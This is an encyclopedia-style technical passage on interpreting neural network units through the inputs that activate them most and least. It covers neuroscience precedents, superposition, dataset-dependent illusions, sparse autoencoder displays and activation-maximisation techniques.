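# Interpreting neural network units and components by the inputs that activate them most and least

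## Units, axes and preferred inputs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training goal, but the training procedure sets the millions or billions of connection strengths, so nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle will stand for. Interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards. One of its oldest methods is to pick a number inside the network, run many inputs through, and look at the inputs that produced its highest values, and sometimes its lowest. If the inputs with the highest values are all photographs of aeroplanes, a natural guess is that the number has something to do with aeroplanes.

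Guesses of this kind have often proved correct. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists early findings from inspecting neurons one at a time. In networks that process text, some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line, although nobody had trained them to.

### Activations as coordinates

A *unit* is any single number inside a network that varies with the input, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. The usual example is a neuron. Many image networks slide small filters over every position of the picture, and each filter's output, a *channel*, is a grid of numbers. Researchers reduce the grid to one number per image, for instance by averaging over all positions, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) does.

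The table shows an invented example in which a layer of three neurons responds to four photographs. The first three columns of numbers are the neurons' activations, and the last two are scores on directions that mix neurons 1 and 2.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Car | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
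| Horse | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4.8 | −3.6 |
| Beach | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each photograph is a point with three coordinates; the cat is at (5, 5, 0). These points lie in the layer's *activation space*, which has one dimension per neuron. An *axis*, or direction, is a line through that space. Neuron 1 is an axis, (1, 0, 0), but an axis can also run at a slant to the neuron axes. A photograph's score on a slanted axis is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. For the cat on the first mixed direction, that gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 7. This operation is called projecting the point onto the axis.

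The choice of axis changes the ranking. The car and the cat score highest on neuron 1, and the horse and the cat score highest on neuron 2. On the first mixed direction, the cat scores well above the other photographs. Scores on the second mixed direction run from positive to negative, with the car at one end, or *pole*, and the horse at the other. Together with neuron 3, the two mixed directions describe the four photographs as completely as the three neurons do. A set of axes chosen to describe a layer is called a *basis*. Mathematicians require a basis to have exactly as many independent axes as there are dimensions, but interpretability researchers also use sets with far more axes.

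An activation of 5 means nothing by itself. Its size is arbitrary, because doubling a neuron's activations and halving the weights that multiply them in the next layer would leave the network's output unchanged. Interpreting an activation therefore requires comparing it with the neuron's activations on many other inputs. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars. The training data had no label for aeroplanes, but one unit responded strongly to them. On photographs from a different collection, a simple cut-off on that unit's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

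### Preferred stimuli in the cat's visual cortex

Neuroscientists had faced the same difficulty with living cells. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began using electrodes to record from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, listening to the impulses over a loudspeaker while they projected patterns onto the retina. Their mentor Stephen Kuffler had found that cells in the retina respond well to small round spots, so they started with spots and rings, but the cortical cells barely reacted. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled one cell that they studied for nine hours, with no result for the first three or four. Then, as they slid a piece of glass carrying a black dot into the projector, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass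 cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of angles.

*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) draws on 24 cats and 45 cells, each cell observed for two to nine hours. One cell responded weakly to a round spot 1° across in the middle of its field of view, and not at all to an 8° spot that covered the whole field. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, but not to a horizontal slit of the same size. Hubel and Wiesel needed the stimuli that failed as well as the one that worked to reach their explanation, which was that light excited the cell in a central strip and suppressed it in regions on either side. The vertical slit filled the strip and missed the sides, while the horizontal slit crossed both.

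The discovery made *orientation selectivity* the guiding idea of their later work on visual cells, as Haueis (2016) recounts in *The life of the cortical column*. It also exposed a weakness of the approach, since a search can only find the best stimulus among those the experimenter tries. If an accident had not widened the search, they would have recorded this cell as unresponsive, however thoroughly they tested it with spots and rings.

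Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present the study of artificial units as a direct continuation of this work, and they keep the neuroscientists' term *preferred stimulus* for an input that drives a unit strongly. Artificial units are far more convenient to study because a researcher can record all of them at once on millions of inputs, without an animal or a nine-hour limit on recording. The highest-ranking inputs in a collection are a unit's *top inputs* and the lowest-ranking are its *bottom inputs*. A researcher can also build an input from scratch by *activation maximisation*, an optimisation that adjusts the input until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Real photographs are more ambiguous than Hubel and Wiesel's plain slits. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a bird on a branch ranks first, the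 unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit's top inputs are often of several unrelated kinds. Such units are called *polysemantic*. Neuron 1 in the table, for example, responds to both cars and cats. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an early example from an image classifier. For one unit deep in the network, the optimisation kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever it started. By the time Elhage, Hume and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons that matched a single clear property of the input seemed rare in large language models.

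Whether inputs are "unrelated" is a human judgement, and sometimes a hard one. A unit that responds to human faces and lions' faces might be mixing two concepts or detecting faces in general. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts, which a display of top inputs cannot establish.

One explanation is that a large model can plausibly represent more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that has about 5 million neurons and probably holds information about more people than that. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in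 activation space.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the smallest possible case, two features on one neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation goes up by 1 when a picture contains a dog and down by 1 when it contains a boat. A later layer that reads positive values as dogs and negative values as boats makes a mistake only when both appear, because they cancel to zero, the same value as for a picture with neither. If dogs and boats each appear independently in one picture out of a hundred, both appear in one picture out of ten thousand. Sharing a neuron therefore causes few errors as long as features are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs.

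A layer of *n* neurons has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so larger layers have much more room for extra features. Features on almost perpendicular directions interfere slightly with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store extra features despite this interference. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how sparse the features were. When features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results carry over to real networks.

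A trained image network provides some evidence that features behave like directions that add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, compared the network's activations on a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two sets of activations was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the effect was clear in the activations but absent in the raw pixels.

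Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two neurons each store one feature, and then both feature directions are rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone looking at their top inputs would call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Polysemantic units also appear in models with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network.

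### Which axes to look along

If a layer's features are merely rotated relative to its neurons, another set of perpendicular axes will separate them. But if the layer has more features than neurons, there are too few perpendicular axes to give each feature its own.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions in the same layer, using handwritten digits and ordinary photographs. Both sets looked equally meaningful by eye, and they concluded that the whole space carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect individual neurons to matter in many layers. Neurons' axes differ from other directions only in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as setting negative values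 to zero. Most layers do this, which encourages features to line up with those axes during training.

Individual neurons do better than random directions in quantitative tests. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) scored how well units matched labelled visual concepts, and the scores fell significantly after a random rotation of the axes. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that single neurons predicted features better than random combinations of neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues probably saw no difference because they judged a few top images by eye, which is a lenient test. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, and a direction chosen with some care might do better than a neuron.

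Three kinds of axis are the main candidates. Neurons are the axes built into the network's design. *Principal components* are perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the variance in the activations each one captures, and a layer has at most as many of them as it has dimensions. The third kind is the units of a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from many units, only a few of which are active at once. These units can outnumber the layer's dimensions many times over.

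### Response, attribution and use

Top inputs bear on the question "what makes this unit respond?", and people slide easily from there to questions that need other methods.

Input attribution methods estimate which parts of an input mattered for a single output. A saliency map, for instance, estimates how much a small change to each pixel of an image would alter the prediction and highlights the pixels with the most influence. It need not refer to any unit in the network. Barez and colleagues note that such a map does not show how the network represents those pixels internally, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

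Finding out what the network does with a unit requires an *intervention*, which means changing the unit's activation and observing the effect. A unit may respond to snow every time without any later layer using the response. Bau and colleagues tested this in their scene classifier by forcing units to output zero. Of the 512 units in the layer, the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%).

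The same group also studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens, where one unit was highly active in the regions that showed lampshades. A display of its top pictures would look just like the display for a lampshade detector. But the unit was part of the computation that drew the lampshade, and it could not have been detecting anything because it activated before the picture existed.

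## Showing the real inputs that activate a unit most

Making a display of top inputs involves several choices, and some of them can change what the unit appears to represent.

### From a dataset to a display

The dataset matters most, because the display can only show inputs from it. For image networks, researchers often use the training or test set. Language models are trained on so much text that researchers process only a sample. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data of a small language model, taking only ten from each passage. This limit keeps one long document from filling the display, but it can also leave out the token that activates the unit most.

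To rank whole inputs, researchers usually take either the maximum or the mean of a unit's activations over the positions in an image or the tokens in a text. Suppose a unit's activation is 9 on one token of a 100-token passage and 0 on the rest, while in another passage it is 2 on every token. The first passage ranks higher by maximum (9 against 2), but the second ranks higher by mean (2 against 0.09). *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that rewrite text to activate chosen units, distinguishes local units, which activate sharply on single tokens, from global units, whose activation can spread over a whole paragraph, as with a detector for French. The maximum suits local units, while the mean suits global ones. In photographs, the mean favours a texture that fills the frame over a small bird in one corner. The maximum also favours long texts, which have more chances to contain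 a high value. Many text displays avoid choosing between the two by ranking single tokens and showing each with some of the surrounding text.

Sorting inputs by activation tends to put repeats at the top. In *SharedSAE* (2026), which applies one dictionary to several language models, the 50 highest activations of one unit came from 38 to 43 distinct passages, depending on the model. To show more varied texts, the paper displays the examples ranked first, fifth and tenth instead of the top three. Removing exact copies rarely does harm, but removing inputs that look alike is riskier, because a unit that responds to one breed of dog or one standard copyright notice will then seem broader than it is.

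Researchers choose the number of examples to show mostly out of habit. Nguyen and colleagues describe nine images as common practice and warn that all nine may be of one kind even when the unit responds to several. For text, the examples shown are an even smaller share of the unit's activations. A unit active on one token in a thousand has 100,000 activations in a sample of 100 million tokens, so a display of the top 20 shows one in 5,000 of them.

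Finally, the display marks where in each input the unit was active. For images, this can be a crop around the most active position or a heatmap laid over the picture. A crop helps to show whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch if it contains only one of them. Text displays colour the tokens by activation. The coloured token may not be the one that caused the activation, because in most language models an activation can depend on all the earlier text. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a unit for DNA sequences could become active only after the first few tokens of a sequence. Their displays show four tokens on either side of the chosen one, which is enough to recognise DNA but would leave out a cue from three sentences earlier.

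### A display for one unit of a language model

The same team built unusually full displays for the 4,096 units of a sparse autoencoder, which they had trained on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. The display for unit A/1/3450, which responds to Arabic script, contains the top passages, a histogram of all the unit's activations above zero, and passages sampled from several intervals between zero and the maximum. It also lists the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next, and underlines the words in each passage that the model predicted better or worse after the researchers set the unit to zero.

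Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this unit is active. The team used an automatic test for Arabic script to break the histogram down by activation. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic where the unit was barely active, compared with 98% above an activation of 5. The top passages all come from the strongly active range, so a viewer needs samples from lower intervals to see that the unit's weakest activations are mostly on other text. These samples overrepresent strong activations, because evenly spaced intervals give a handful of strong activations as much room as a great many weak ones.

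In randomly chosen passages of Arabic, the unit stayed at zero on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another unit was active on exactly those five. A list of top inputs could not have shown this, because it contains only inputs on which the unit responded.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for a neuron that responded to Arabic script as the unit did. They checked the top 20 examples for every neuron in the layer and found Arabic script in only one example. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, one was in Cyrillic and the rest were in English. The neuron whose activations followed the Arabic unit's most closely responded to a mixture of foreign languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone who read only the neurons' top inputs would have seen almost no sign that the network recognises Arabic script.

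*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents similar displays for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge activate the best-known unit most, and other bridges and tourist attractions activate it more weakly. The unit also responds to photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had learned only from text. The researchers picked them by hand, so the photographs show that the unit can respond to pictures but are poor evidence of how selective it is among pictures in general.

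### From the display to a claim about the unit

The usual conclusion from such a display is that the unit represents some property, for example Arabic script. It depends on five premises:

1. The top inputs share a property that a viewer can see.
2. That property raises the unit's activation.
3. It does so over the whole range of activations, including the weaker ones.
4. The dataset contains the kinds of input to which the unit responds.
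5. The network uses the unit for that property.

A more modest claim, that the passages that most activate the unit in a certain corpus are in Arabic, requires only the first premise.

That first premise fails if viewers cannot find a shared property, or if they find one just as readily in inputs picked at random. A later section covers experiments on how well people do this. Labelled data can make viewers less reliant on their own judgement. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examined autoencoder units on a collection of bird photographs with detailed annotations, and the top images for one unit shared a white throat and black eyes. A shared property is informative only if it is rarer in the rest of the dataset, so the black eyes are weak evidence, because many birds have them. And since every picture showed a bird, a unit that responded even more strongly to pandas could have had the same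 top images.

One can refute the second premise by writing new inputs that have the property and finding that they don't activate the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two such cases from Neuronpedia, a public directory of autoencoder units with automatically written labels. One unit's label was about instructions for web development, but texts written to match it produced no activation. The unit actually responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another unit's label named third-person singular verbs, but the unit responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels are plausible, since developers do write web applications in Dart and "hates" is a third-person singular verb. The examples had the labeled property, but it was much broader than the one that activated the unit.

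The third premise is false if weak activations come from unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when a viewer sees only the top examples, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) likewise found the higher ranges of activation easier to interpret. Testing the fifth premise requires an intervention like the one on the ski-resort units. If switching the unit off changes nothing related to the property, the premise is false.

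The fourth premise is easier to overlook, because a display doesn't show what the dataset lacked. The obvious test is to examine the same unit with a different dataset.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) ran that test on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected top sentences from four corpora: Wikipedia, a collection of books, questions from Quora, and a standard test set that pairs questions with Wikipedia sentences. Google had trained BERT on the first two.

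Within a single corpus, the sentences that activated a neuron most often seemed to share one simple pattern, but that pattern could change with the corpus. The main example was neuron 221, which a researcher using only one of the four corpora would have interpreted differently depending on the corpus. Annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, where 1 would mean the same pattern in every corpus and 4 would mean a different pattern in each. The top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

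One of the paper's three explanations is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and the slices lie in different parts of BERT's activation space. The top inputs are the sentences at the edge of a slice, so they differ between corpora. Similarly, the most northerly villages in Italy are in the Alps, while the most northerly towns on the Norwegian mainland are fishing ports. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that the north–south axis represents mountains, and someone who saw only the Norwegian list might conclude that it represents fish.

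The next explanation is that sentences close together in BERT's activation space tend to have similar meanings. The few sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent anything. This would explain the patterns found along random directions, and perhaps the similar result that Szegedy and colleagues got by inspecting images. The remaining explanation is that annotators sometimes see a pattern where there is none.

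The paper therefore distinguishes between directions that track a property in all text, only within one corpus, or only within a small cluster of similar sentences. A display from one corpus is not enough to tell which kind a direction is. Many of the neurons' patterns were probably real within their own corpus, and the mistake was to extend them to English as a whole.

It is less clear how far the numbers apply to other units. BERT's embeddings are sums of contributions from many layers, and the network does not apply a nonlinear function to each of their coordinates separately. The argument of Elhage and colleagues in the previous section therefore gives little reason to expect a single neuron to be more meaningful than a random direction. Neurons in other kinds of layer, or autoencoder units, might have more stable meanings, but they would need the same test.

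### Other networks, other datasets

Image networks have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies scenes. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons with the visual concepts that matched them best, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. About half of the neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

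Some disagreements were mild. One neuron got "plant" from one collection and "potted plant" from the other, and another got "runway" and "airplane", which tend to appear in the same photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether polysemantic neurons explained the rest, since a neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses would get whichever label was easier to find in the collection. A neuron's match with the concept from the other collection usually fell below the method's threshold, so most of these neurons did not simply have two good labels. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the collections' content differs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

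*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for autoencoder units. It studied two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using examples from four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. One language model described each unit from its examples, and another scored how well the description predicted the unit's activations. Units that scored well on one corpus did not always score well on another. For the most stable of the four scores used, consistent differences between units accounted for only 15% of the variation across corpora in Pythia and 41% in Apertus.

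Some of this looks like the BERT illusion again, but it is hard to say how much, because drawing a new random sample from the *same* corpus disrupted the scores about as much as changing the corpus did, with 18% for Pythia and 7% for Apertus. Sampling noise might therefore explain much of the instability. Each corpus contained only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, about a three-hundredth of the sample that Bricken and colleagues used. The wording of the descriptions also stayed similar when the corpus changed. Either the apparent meanings were more stable than in BERT, or the automatic measures of similarity were too coarse to detect the change.

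The choice of corpus also affected how many units had any activating examples to show. For Pythia, 258 of the sampled units had at least one in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. The rest would have had an empty display. Templeton and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale. In their largest autoencoder, which had about 34 million units, roughly 65% were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Some of these units may be left over from training and never respond to anything, and others may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

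Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels from Neuronpedia on forms of text that a model sees less often. The test used Google's Gemma-3-27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne selected units that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. These units failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as to an English rewording. They failed to respond to Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as to Latin Serbian.

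Karne notes that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the selection required a response to the English original. The comparison between alphabets does not have this bias. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their active units on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences, so a good deal of the meaning does carry across languages. But neither a label such as "violent content" nor a display full of English passages shows in which languages the unit will fail to respond to that content.

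### Choosing better data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. This is difficult for large language models because the companies that build them rarely publish that data. Templeton and colleagues took their passages from two public sources, the Pile and Common Crawl, which did not contain the user-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. They caution that units specialised in such conversations may not show up clearly.

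Another option is to use a broad mixture of texts. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) assembled 5,000 texts in fixed proportions, including 850 of mathematics or science, 850 of computer code and 400 in Chinese, so that no one domain would dominate the results. The paper studied how large activations get, which has little to do with meaning, but the same mixture would suit a display. However, if a unit responds to both recipes and legal contracts but slightly more to contracts, the top 20 examples from a balanced mixture may all be contracts. Separate displays for each domain would reveal the recipes. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly advise testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

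With autoencoders, the choice of data also matters at an earlier stage, because the units themselves depend on the training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives an example from a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in activation space connected with refusing requests. An autoencoder trained on the Pile could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable units, and its most relevant unit was coarse. An autoencoder trained on chat data did better. Searching more conversations for top inputs would not reveal a good refusal unit in the first autoencoder, because its dictionary did not contain one.

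## Constructing an input that maximises activation

Activation maximisation constructs an input that maximises a unit's activation, instead of picking one from a dataset. The method works best on inputs that can change by small amounts. Most of the research is on images because a pixel's brightness can be adjusted slightly, while a word cannot.

### Gradient ascent on an image

Let *a(x)* be a unit's activation on an image *x*. The method looks for the image

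*x\** = argmax over *x* of [*a(x)* − *λR(x)*],

which means the image that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. *R(x)* is a penalty that is high for images unlike photographs, and the number *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

There are far too many possible images to try them all. Researchers instead start from random noise and improve it step by step, using the same calculus that trains networks. In training, the gradient shows how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error. Here the weights stay frozen, and the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation. Each step moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps:

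new *x* = old *x* + *ε* × (gradient of *a* − *λ* × gradient of *R*),

where *ε* is the step size. For most of the pictures in their influential article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 such steps. The process ends at an image that no small change would improve, though a very different image might activate the unit more.

The target can be a neuron at one position, a whole channel, or one of the network's outputs. For outputs, researchers disagree about what to maximise. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image built to activate the output for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the output for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximising the output's share of the layer's total response, so that the image shows what distinguishes the target. But a share is often easiest to increase by suppressing the other outputs,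 and Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by maximising the raw score.

The main argument for optimising an input is that it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. With the bird on the branch, optimisation favours adding the branch only if the branch itself raises the activation. The method also doesn't require the training data, which may be unavailable.

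### Why the plain version produces noise

This argument has a problem when *λ* = 0. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for an image classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person.

The optimiser can get a large activation by making many tiny changes that don't add up to any object. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number ranges from 0 to 1, and moving it in the right direction raises the activation by 0.01 times the distance moved. Changing one number by 0.01, too little to notice, then raises the activation by only 0.0001, but changing all of them by that much raises it by about 15. Starting from a photograph instead of noise often gives an *adversarial example*, such as a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the network classifies as an ostrich.

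The noise consists mostly of fine, rapidly alternating patterns. Olah and colleagues attribute part of this to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say the full explanation is unknown. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit normally responds to tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

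### Penalties, random shifts and waves

The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods suppress fine noise, but they also suppress sharp edges, which are part of what many units respond to.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This favours patterns that still activate the unit after moving a few pixels, such as a dog's face, over patterns that activate it only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

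Olah and colleagues also changed how the computer stores the image. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light and dark to fine stripes, and a *Fourier parameterisation* stores these waves instead of the pixels. Because the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones in photographs, they scaled the waves so that a step of a given size changes the broad ones more. The optimiser can still reach every image, but it tends to settle the overall layout before the details. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads to a different final image.

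These remedies worked well on the networks of the time but less well on later ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the resulting images had much more of their energy in fine waves than photographs do, which had not happened with the older network VGG.

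Their alternative, MACO, removes that freedom. Each wave has a *magnitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (where its crests fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases. This can still produce objects, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO has half as many numbers to optimise and does not need *λ*, though it still uses random crops and a little added noise.

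Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks would classify the images as intended. They optimised 500 images for the transformer FlexiViT, each for a different class, and ran six other classifiers on them. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 64% of the MACO images and 30% of the Fourier images. In another experiment, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would activate an output unit more. People who had seen MACO images of the unit did significantly better than people who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images of the unit.

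More natural images produced lower activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise from MACO, the average score of the target class rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but a standard measure of distance from real photographs also rose, from 208 to 325. They add that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation, since showing what a network responds to may sometimes require an unnatural image. MACO could not produce a picture full of very fine stripes for a unit that responds to them, because it fixes the magnitudes.

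### Learned priors

All these methods make small regions of the image look more natural, but they do little to make the whole image look natural. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain several fragments of shiny green skin instead of one pepper. The network may have learned to recognise only the skin, or it may have learned the shape too, and adding more skin was an easier way to increase the activation.

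A *generator network* is a separate network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the code has 4,096 numbers. The optimiser adjusts the code *h* to maximise the activation *a(G(h))*, where *G(h)* is the generated picture. This limits the search to pictures that the generator can produce, so the results show whole objects with natural colours and coherent shapes.

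The drawback is that the generator contributes part of the picture. It draws whole peppers because it learned from photographs of whole peppers, so a whole pepper in the result no longer shows that the classifier learned the shape. Assumptions about which images are plausible are called a *prior*, and a generator is a strong one. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a scale from no prior, which gives noise, to dataset examples, which are as realistic as possible but include everything that accompanies the cause of the activation. A stronger prior makes the image easier to read but weakens the original argument for optimisation, because a generator that learned from photographs of birds on branches may well draw a branch even if the branch does not affect the activation.

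### A distribution instead of a maximum

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to maximising at all. The image that maximises *a(x)* − *λR(x)* is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*a(x)* − *λR(x)*), so the penalty acts as a prior, usually a crude one. With many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, among lists of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable list is all zeros, but nearly all lists lie at a distance of about 32 from it.

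They look instead for a whole distribution of images, *q*. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and otherwise it must stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, *p*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*q(x)*/*p(x)*) over images drawn from *q*, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

*q(x)* = *p(x)* exp(*βa(x)*) / *Z*,

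where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and *β* is larger when the required activation is higher. Suppose that 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. With *β* = 1, the shares become 43%, 32% and 26%. Strongly activating images are now much more common, but the weaker ones remain in the sample, and no cut-off decides which images count.

Nobody has a formula for *p*, so the paper uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the method pushes the picture slightly towards higher activation. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 units they had obtained from the image model DINOv3 with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared the results with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of a diffusion model, and tuned all the methods to reach similar activations. Four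 people, who did not know which method made which images, rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95.

The difference is large, but the raters judged clarity, and the study did not test whether their descriptions predicted the unit's response to new images. A model trained to produce realistic pictures has an advantage when raters judge clarity, whichever unit guides it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

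### Searching with words

Computing gradients requires access to the network's internal workings. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a loop that only reads the unit's activation. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on the pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes another concept. The loop starts from ten ImageNet labels, the five highest-scoring and five random ones, and runs ten times. Finally, the language model suggests one broader concept that covers the best three.

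For one neuron, the initial labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search found "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The language model had proposed about a quarter of the winning concepts during the search. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photographs. When they removed the volcano from a photograph, the activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" fell to nearly zero. Some cases were less clear because the edit failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture.

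On a network trained to resist adversarial changes, LINE's pictures often activated units less than DiffExplainer's did. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the difference to visual noise that gradient methods exploit and LINE cannot produce. But LINE can also fail to find the right concept. It did poorly on a unit connected with graduation attire, probably because none of its starting labels were related. More generally, it can only find concepts that a language model can name and an image generator can draw, which seriously limits its use on medical scans or textures that have no name.

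### Synthetic images for regions of the brain

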